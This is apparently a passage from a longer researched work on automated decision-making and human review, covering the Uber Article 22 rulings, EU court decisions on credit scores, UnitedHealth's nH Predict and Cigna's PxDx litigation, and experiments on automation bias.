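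Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam who commented on the Uber rulings, reads the article as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. The word "right" might otherwise suggest that a driver has to object before the article protects him.

The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty, because a firm can avoid the prohibition by giving a person some part in the decision. The firm may then also avoid its duty under Article 15 of the same law to give people meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions. If a human made the decision, the driver can still ask for a copy of his data, but he loses this claim to an explanation. A reviewer who approves whatever appears on her screen could therefore leave him worse off than no reviewer at all. To prevent this, courts and regulators ask whether the human involvement was meaningful.

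### The same reviewers before two courts

On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account. According to van Helden's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (2021), Uber had described a thorough investigation by a specialised team. If two trained employees had examined each case and agreed on it, software had not decided alone.

The court did apply Article 22 in a case against Ola, a similar ride-hailing app. It found that Ola had made a fully automated decision and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two Dutch legal scholars, noted that no court in the Netherlands had recognised a right to such an explanation before.

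A month later, in an apparent reversal, the district court annulled the dismissals of six other Uber drivers as automated decisions and ordered the company to restore their accounts within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) explains that Uber had not contested the case, so the court accepted the union's claims by default. The court therefore did not test any evidence about Uber's reviewers.

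The four drivers from the first case appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber again relied on its two reviewers, but this time the judges asked what the reviewers had contributed. For the three drivers it had not interviewed, Uber did not explain how human judgment had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Cracow, Poland, and that Uber had not shown its investigations to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

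The court concluded that Uber had dismissed these three drivers by automated means alone and had broken Article 22. It ruled the other way on the driver Uber had interviewed, because the interview made it plausible enough that a human had intervened.

The district court had accepted a description of the procedure, but the appeal court asked for evidence that staff had followed it. The procedure was strong on paper, since either reviewer could have saved an account by disagreeing and both had to consider facts the software did not have. Only Uber could show whether they had done so, because it employed the reviewers and held their records. It therefore seems fair that the company lost when it failed to provide that evidence.

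An interview is an imperfect test, however. A reviewer could spend an hour comparing a driver's route with traffic reports and reach a careful decision without calling anyone. She could also call the driver after making up her mind. But an interview gives the driver a chance to mention something that isn't in the data, such as a closed road. If the Cracow team had recorded what it checked and how often it cleared a driver, Uber might have convinced the court without interviews.

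### Trade secrets and the cost of silence

Uber also refused to explain how its software had assessed the drivers. It argued that the information included trade secrets about its fraud controls, which cheats could use to avoid detection and competitors could copy.

This argument has some merit. Drivers who take needless detours, or accept trips they don't intend to complete, waste passengers' money and time. ITV News put the number of Uber drivers in the United Kingdom alone at 70,000, far too many for staff to watch every trip. If Uber announced that it investigates anyone who cancels more than ten trips a week, a dishonest driver could avoid investigation by cancelling nine.

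The appeal court accepted that the law lets a company withhold a copy of some data to protect other people's rights, but it found no such exception for information about the existence and logic of automated decisions. Uber also had not argued that it needed to refuse the whole request to protect its secrets. According to the trade publication TaxiPoint, the court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why the company had dismissed them.

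The district court accepted Uber's explanation in one driver's case but not in the cases of two others, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). On 5 October 2023 the court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 for failing to comply, at €4,000 a day for 146 days. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) quotes the judge as calling the failure serious. The union ADCU said in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge had also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business. Uber maintained that it had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

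The facts an accused driver needs often reveal less than the rule for detecting fraud would. If Uber names the trips it considers fraudulent, an innocent driver can look for a receipt or a passenger's message that explains them, while a guilty driver learns little because he already knows what he did. An organised group could still work out the rule by collecting many of Uber's explanations. That risk may justify withholding an exact threshold, but it hardly justifies telling a driver only that he committed fraud.

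### When a score is already a decision

Eight months after the Uber appeal, the EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to make their payments. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving unfavourable information from the agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its clients made the lending decisions.

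The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to a Dutch government letter to the senate, published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), this holds even if a human makes the final decision.

The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the loan refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for reasons, and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency knew, but it could have replied that it had made no decision. Ines, the cleaner, received the same kind of answer from her employer's software supplier. Under the ruling, a company that produces a decisive score can no longer avoid Article 22 merely because someone else acts on it.

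Read too broadly, the ruling could cover almost any software that helps to select people for a check. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection regulator, advised the government that authorities do not need a specific law to select cases with software if staff then meaningfully assess whether the person should face any consequences. Authorities must also examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards. On this view, the timing of the consequence matters. A fraud flag is only a selection if it sends a file to a reviewer, but if it immediately blocks a driver's account, he loses work before anyone reads the file.

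Courts and regulators have since applied Article 22 to other scores. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025. Two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

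### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer could not afford it. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

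The court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either. The agency might satisfy the law by telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. The ruling went against scholars who had doubted that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Metikoš cites a well-known article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi whose title denied that the right existed.

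A company may still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally let companies refuse access if it endangered a trade secret.

This is more favorable to companies than the Amsterdam appeal ruling in one respect, because it lets them ask to keep even the logic of a decision secret. But someone outside the company has to agree, and can inspect the information first.

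### How a fraud score would fare

Some of the Ola drivers had asked the company for what Ola called a "fraud probability score", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of their appeal. A hypothetical driver with such a score shows how the two European rulings would work together.

Tomás drives in Lisbon and often waits near a hospital. Builders close the main entrance for two weeks, so passengers cannot find his car and 14 of his trips end in cancellations. The software compares him with other drivers and gives him a fraud score of 0.93, which triggers a review because it is above 0.90. Two employees see the score and the list of cancellations, confirm the fraud after two minutes, and close his account.

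Under the SCHUFA ruling, Tomás could argue that the score was the decision because the employees drew strongly on it. Unlike in SCHUFA, one company both produced the score and acted on it, so it could not refer him to an outside agency. But a court could still ask how far the closure depended on the score.

The company might reply that its reviewers usually confirm high scores because the software is usually right. If 990 of 1,000 flagged drivers were cheating, careful reviewers would confirm about 99 per cent of the flags and reviewers who never opened a file would confirm all of them, so the company's records would look almost the same. A court would learn more from how reviewers handled the ten innocent drivers. Careful reviewers would have cleared most of them, perhaps by noticing that all of Tomás's cancellations happened at one entrance, while inattentive reviewers would have dismissed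 them with the rest.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the company would have to tell Tomás that his cancellations had raised his score and, roughly, how the software had used them. It might add that with eight cancellations he would have stayed below the threshold. The court suggested this kind of explanation because it is easy to understand, but it is also the kind that would help a cheat most. The company could ask a judge to let it withhold the number while disclosing the 14 trips, which Tomás could use to show that the entrance had been closed.

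He might have to wait a long time for the list. The four Uber drivers sued in October 2020, and three years later two of them still lacked an adequate explanation. A driver who cannot work in the meantime may give up before getting one.

### The fine of 2026

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens made a separate finding against Uber in August 2026 and fined it €824.99 million. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, called it the second-largest penalty under the GDPR. The case concerned incidents from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, represented before the French regulator by the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme.

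According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of case. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The Amsterdam drivers had challenged permanent closures made after a supposed human review, but the regulator also objected to blocks that took effect before any human had looked at the case. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

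Uber disputes the finding about permanent closures, saying it never automated them. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and drivers can dispute them. Blocking an account immediately can make sense while a suspected fraud is in progress, since a reviewer might need hours to reach the file. But even a short block can hurt a driver who lives on each day's fares, so its length and the speed of the review matter a good deal.

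The company also argued that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people lost income in total.

Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary from October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The appeal may well change the amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis showing that companies had overturned or were still contesting close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

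Uber answered for these decisions as a company, in court and before the regulator. Neither proceeding had to establish who wrote ERAF's rules or which two employees approved each closure. Somebody presumably chose the rules ERAF applied, and nothing in the drivers' case suggests a responsibility gap. The two reviewers had the formal power to stop a closure, but a decision owner also needs information and time. Uber did not show that the reviewers had used either.

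### Article 22 under revision

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace people's right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone with a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions. It would also state that a company may use software alone even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make the contract exception easier to rely on, since a driver could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary just because Uber had staff who could do the work.

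National governments appear reluctant to change Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among them left the change out. The European Parliament was still working on the data protection part of the package in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A separate EU directive on platform work adds rules for companies such as Uber.

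Dutch officials have meanwhile tried to explain what the existing article requires. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the regulator's guidance on meaningful human intervention. In an earlier draft, the regulator said that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it. In April 2026, the regulator consulted the public on a second document, about explanations and the limits of trade secrecy. Its survey that month found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

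A new lawsuit would extend Article 22 from dismissals to everyday pay. The Dutch foundation WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, and summarises its summons in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. It argues that software alone decides which driver gets a trip and how much he earns from it. Economists the foundation hired estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in their Dutch data now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The court has not yet tested these figures.

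Reviewers in Cracow could examine suspected fraud case by case, but no staff could approve every fare quickly enough for waiting passengers. If the court finds that trip offers and pay affect drivers significantly enough, Uber may have to rely on an exception, most plausibly that its contracts with drivers could not work without automated decisions. The foundation argues that no exception applies.

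## UnitedHealth, Cigna and algorithms in decisions to refuse care

UnitedHealth and Cigna, two large American health insurers, use software to help decide which care to pay for. Officially, a doctor makes the final decision to refuse payment on medical grounds, but patients have sued both companies, claiming that in practice the software decided. Uber lost its appeal in Amsterdam because it could not show what its human reviewers had contributed. The insurers' nurses and doctors have professional training and formal authority, but their employer sets their targets and workload.

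Most of the evidence concerns UnitedHealth. It comes from a US Senate inquiry, a lawsuit that has not reached trial, and journalists who obtained internal documents, so several of the central claims are still allegations.

### How nH Predict works

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to provide the coverage. The insurer therefore saves money if a member leaves a nursing facility sooner or recovers at home instead. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about US$14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about US$1,907.

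UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this stage of care for UnitedHealth and other insurers. The company renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth's program nH Predict uses details such as a new patient's age, diagnosis and physical abilities to compare her with similar people in a database of about six million patients. It then estimates how many days of care she will need, as described in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The output also covers her mobility, cognitive capacity and likely discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

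UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of who decides. Care coordinators, whom journalists usually call case managers, are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals who work with the patient and the facility. They may approve care but not refuse it. If they cannot tell whether the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a doctor who reviews the patient's records and decides. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan for future care.

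One patient's case shows how the estimate could also be used in the decision to stop paying for care. In March 2023 Ross and Herman, two reporters at the health news site STAT, described a patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. The program predicted that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Two days before the insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough to leave. The Senate report describes what appears to be the same case. The patient entered the facility in June 2019, and according to her lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

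The medical director gave a medical reason, so the records do not prove that the program made the decision. But the time that similar patients needed is weak evidence of whether this patient had recovered. If half of them went home after 10 days and half after 24, the average would be 17 days, which would be wrong for all of them. Such an average can still help a nursing home plan its beds.

### Targets for staying close to the prediction

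STAT later reported that naviHealth had made the prediction a target for its staff. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, case managers first had to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and later within 1 per cent. Employees who did not comply could lose their jobs, according to STAT's summary of its investigation in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

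The summary calls the one per cent target an overall one, so naviHealth probably averaged it over many patients. One per cent of a single 16.6-day stay is about four hours, and no nurse can time a recovery that precisely. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. She can exceed that total by 3.4 days and still meet the target. If one patient catches an infection, she can let that patient stay an extra week, but she then has to shorten the other stays by a total of nearly four days to meet the target.

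Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* reports that UnitedHealth told STAT the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that those decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This may be true even if the targets existed, because coordinators choose which cases a doctor sees. Approving another week would move a coordinator further from her target, so she would have a reason to refer doubtful cases instead. Some of those referrals would end in refusals she had no power to issue herself.

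STAT found that the medical directors deferred to the algorithm instead of looking at each referral afresh, even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), Herman said that some UnitedHealth employees described the situation as a "moral crisis".

STAT based its reporting on internal documents and employees' accounts. The patients' original *Complaint* (2023) repeats the claim about the 1 per cent target, and the Senate report mentions pressure on reviewers, but both cite STAT for these points, so neither independently confirms them. UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide does not address how naviHealth evaluated the people who used it.

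### What the Senate inquiry found

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealth refused 8.7 per cent of requests for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, in 2019 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. From the numbers of requests, that works out at roughly 22,000 refusals in the first year and 74,500 in the last. The company's refusal rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent. (The report describes the rise for post-acute care as 172 per cent, but its own rates give 161 per cent.)

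The figures below are initial refusals of requests to admit a patient.

| Type of facility | Year | UnitedHealth | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled nursing | 2019 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| | 2022 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 2019 | 43.6% | 55.4% | 39.3% |
| | 2022 | 71.4% | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 2019 | 53.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| | 2022 | 83.7% | 61.4% | 72.5% |

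UnitedHealth's refusal rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold in three years. The subcommittee's staff connected this rise with naviHealth, since 2022 was the first full year it managed these requests for UnitedHealth. The figures cover requests to enter a facility, but the main complaint about naviHealth's program, nH Predict, is that it cut stays short. However, a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using the program in the hospital to determine the best placement. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the program decided admissions.

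The table also gives reasons to doubt that nH Predict caused the whole rise. UnitedHealth's refusals rose steeply for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals too, and the company has given evidence in court that naviHealth does not use the program for either. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its refusal rate for skilled nursing fell slightly between 2019 and 2022. CVS refused more skilled nursing requests than UnitedHealth in every year. The figures are stronger evidence that UnitedHealth became much stricter about post-acute care than that any one program caused the change.

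UnitedHealth was also testing a model at the time for approving requests automatically. In April 2021 an internal committee learned that the model had led to faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model had made the reviews more accurate, but the minutes do not show whether anyone also checked for missed evidence in the patients' favour. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

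In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to identify refusals that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company might concentrate on these refusals and give less attention to equally wrong ones that nobody would appeal.

The staff wrote that the rates were troubling whether software or human discretion had produced them. They also warned that informal pressure on employees was unlikely to appear in computer code or official communications. An auditor who examined only nH Predict could find that the program was accurate but miss the target set for the employees who used it.

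### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The patients allege in the lawsuit that people who appeal against UnitedHealth's refusals of claims win more than 90 per cent of the time. Many articles and posts say instead that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent, but the patients' figure leaves out everybody who did not appeal.

Few patients appeal when an insurer refuses care. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients appealed about 12 per cent of refused requests in 2023 and won just over 80 per cent of those appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The complaint alleges that only roughly 0.2 per cent of UnitedHealth policyholders appeal.

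Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 120 patients appeal and 96 of them win. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 96 and 976 of the refusals were wrong, or about 10 to 98 per cent, depending on how many of the 880 patients who did not appeal also had good cases.

The people who appeal are not a random sample either. A patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks she has a strong case and a relative can deal with the paperwork. This tends to push the reversal rate above the error rate. But a patient too ill or confused to appeal may have just as strong a case.

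Insurers also have reasons to reverse a refusal on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* explains that if an insurer upholds its refusal, an independent reviewer hears the case next. A loss there lowers the plan's star rating, a published measure of its quality, so an insurer may reverse a refusal that it still thinks was right. It may also receive documents on appeal that it did not have before.

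Estimating an error rate requires checking refusals whether or not patients appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this with a sample from 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests that year. The sample covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so it does not give an error rate for nH Predict.

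In more recent federal figures, patients won about 95 per cent of appeals over skilled nursing care in general and 97 per cent of those over requests that naviHealth had handled. The figures compare only appeals, and the small difference gives little reason to think that naviHealth was unusual. But a company that reverses almost every refusal it reconsiders has good reason to review the rest. Robodebt's administrators had a similar warning from the tribunal's rulings but kept averaging incomes.

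### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care until he died, most of a year later. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth on behalf of all patients it had refused care because of nH Predict, and more patients joined later.

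In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which claims could proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding that nH Predict had decided anything. According to his summary, UnitedHealth denied using the program at all. A later UnitedHealth filing has a section on how coordinators use it, so the denial was presumably about using it for coverage decisions.

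Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had, but Tunheim let them continue. They alleged that UnitedHealth promptly sent a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few people who came close to the final level, so that nobody could finish the process. He also accepted that later payment could not undo the harm to patients who had gone without care.

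The judge dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law governs how insurers make coverage decisions and displaces state law. To decide those claims, the court would have had to judge whether the refusals, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable.

The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. They survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding whether any refusal was medically right. It will have to ask much the same question as the Amsterdam judges asked about Uber's reviewers, though the duty here comes from a contract. UnitedHealth might avoid such claims in future just by mentioning the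 software in its documents.

UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. A magistrate judge refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which she issued in March, requires the company to name the people who developed nH Predict and the members of its internal AI Review Board, which oversees such tools. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 onwards. These records could confirm or refute STAT's account of the targets. The company does not have to hand over the program's source code, data or rules.

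UnitedHealth had objected that thousands of current and former employees were involved in notices ending coverage, too many to identify. The company was using the problem of many hands as a reason to name only the doctors in the named patients' cases. The magistrate judge called its answer insufficient but considered the number of employees when deciding what the company had to provide.

The *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent all affected members. In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

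### Cigna's batches of refusals

Cigna's system, PxDx, is simpler than nH Predict. It compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the two are not an accepted pair, the software puts the claim in a batch for a doctor to refuse. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

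Cigna replied that PxDx checks the codes for common, inexpensive procedures so that it can pay doctors faster. It said the check does not deny anybody care because it takes place after treatment. The distinction is fair, since a patient may have to leave her nursing home if UnitedHealth refuses to cover another week, while a Cigna patient has already had the test. But the Cigna patient may still have to pay for the test herself, and may hesitate to have another.

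Cigna did not explain in its reply why a doctor is needed. A computer can compare codes alone, so a doctor's signature adds nothing to a claim that needs only that comparison. A claim that needs medical judgment cannot be decided in 1.2 seconds, because the doctor would have to open the patient's file to learn why the patient's own physician had ordered an unusual test. A doctor could fairly approve a whole batch after checking a sample of its files, but this would test the rule without showing whether it suited each patient.

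Patients have sued Cigna in federal court in California over PxDx. In October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case.

### The case manager and the signing doctor

naviHealth's case managers did not design nH Predict or, if STAT is right, set the targets for following it. They could see a good deal, because they dealt with the patient, her family and the facility. A case manager could keep a patient in care by approving more days, though she might damage her own record by doing so. Once a medical director had refused, she could argue with him but not overrule him.

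The medical director had both that power and the patient's records. UnitedHealth says that medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks and then review each case individually. Whether he was a decision owner depends on how much time he had and what happened to him if he often disagreed with the prediction. The number of medical directors doesn't show how much time each had unless the number of cases they reviewed is also known.

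A Cigna doctor who signed a batch had the authority to remove any claim from it. She may not have chosen the accepted pairs of codes, and at about a second per claim, she could not have learned the reasons for any one claim. ProPublica's account therefore describes almost pure rubber-stamping. There is no responsibility gap, because somebody chose the list of accepted pairs.

None of these employees is a named defendant in the Minnesota case, where UnitedHealth has to answer for its contracts. Two senators have also demanded further records from UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. The disciplinary records that the court ordered may matter more for individual responsibility. If they show that naviHealth punished case managers for approving care that patients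 needed, the managers who set the targets will have more to explain than the nurses who tried to meet them.

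## Experiments on people who review automated decisions

A human reviewer can be accountable for an automated decision only if she notices when the software is wrong and acts on it. Company records seldom show whether reviewers do this, because nobody has established which of the software's decisions were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many the participants catch.

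Many of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software raised no alert, or act on a mistaken alert although the file contradicts it. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a diagnostic system that had worked well until then. All of them checked the system less than they should have. But people can also trust software too little. After seeing a program make a mistake, they may prefer human judgment even if the program is more accurate, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

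### Automation bias or ordinary prejudice?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments they ran in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, 605 participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Those who believed it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often, so the experiment found no evidence that people are especially inclined to trust software.

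The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a minority that many people stereotype negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. The effect was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert.

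For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and the civil servants may already have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal.

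These experiments compare trust in algorithms with trust in human experts, and people may trust both too much. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that reviewers defer more to software than to experts, but they do not show that reviewers examine the software's advice carefully.

Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which officers received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers can correct the software when it contradicts something they know, but they are much less likely to do so when they share its mistake. This is a particular problem if the software learned from the past decisions of officers like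 them.

### The child welfare hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from real work. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a program that estimates the risk to a child. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending a social worker to the family. The program shows them a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home or receive another call. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the program flags the call for a mandatory investigation, though staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

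The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong data into the program, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the program should have shown. It covered 11,802 calls on which staff had a free choice, from before and after the program was introduced.

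| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---:|
| All calls, both before and after the program arrived | about 45% |
| Calls that deserved a mandatory flag, before the program | 58% |
| Calls that deserved a mandatory flag, after the program | 71% |
| Calls that the program flagged | 66% |
| Calls that the program flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Calls shown as 11 to 15 that deserved a higher score | almost 60% |
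| Other calls shown as 11 to 15 | around 30% |

The program changed which families the staff investigated, but not how many. The staff did not follow it blindly. When the displayed score was middling, they were about twice as likely to investigate if it was too low. They were probably right to do so, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in that band whose score had been too low, and for only 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that band.

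Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They treated these differently only in the highest band, where they investigated 57 per cent of the calls the program had flagged by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged calls. This matters for other kinds of review, because a worker accused of fraud or a parent accused of cheating needs a reviewer who notices when a score is too high. However, the 57 per cent is not an error rate, because the "correct" score was also only the program's estimate, and what the caller said could justify an investigation whatever the score.

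De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The staff had heard the call, and they had the time and access to check the underlying records, which contained the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so the result may not hold for staff hired later. The researchers could not test these conditions separately because they were studying past decisions.

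### Advice from language models

Language models can give a reviewer advice in fluent prose. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible than advice from older systems, but does not test the claim. Recent experiments in hiring and medicine show how people respond to AI advice, though few resemble a manager's review of a dismissal.

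In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, participants chose those candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models used for personnel work. Without AI advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates.

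The candidates in this experiment were similarly qualified, so a participant lost nothing by accepting the recommendation, and no single choice was clearly wrong. The discrimination was visible only across many choices. A reviewer who sees one case at a time might therefore approve a biased system's decisions for years without seeing one she would call mistaken.

In medicine, a wrong answer is easier to identify. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians short patient descriptions with predictions from an AI model that was not a language model. When the predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. *AI Consilium* (2026) includes this experiment in its literature review and notes that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

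The same review describes two randomised trials with more encouraging results. In the first, published in 2025, doctors who used the language model GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors with conventional resources, but took longer. In the second, published in 2026, AI advice improved diagnoses whether doctors received it before or after forming their own opinion. However, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Reviews of such studies find that clinicians with AI do better on average than unaided clinicians, but results vary widely between studies, and there is a considerable risk that disappointing results went unpublished.

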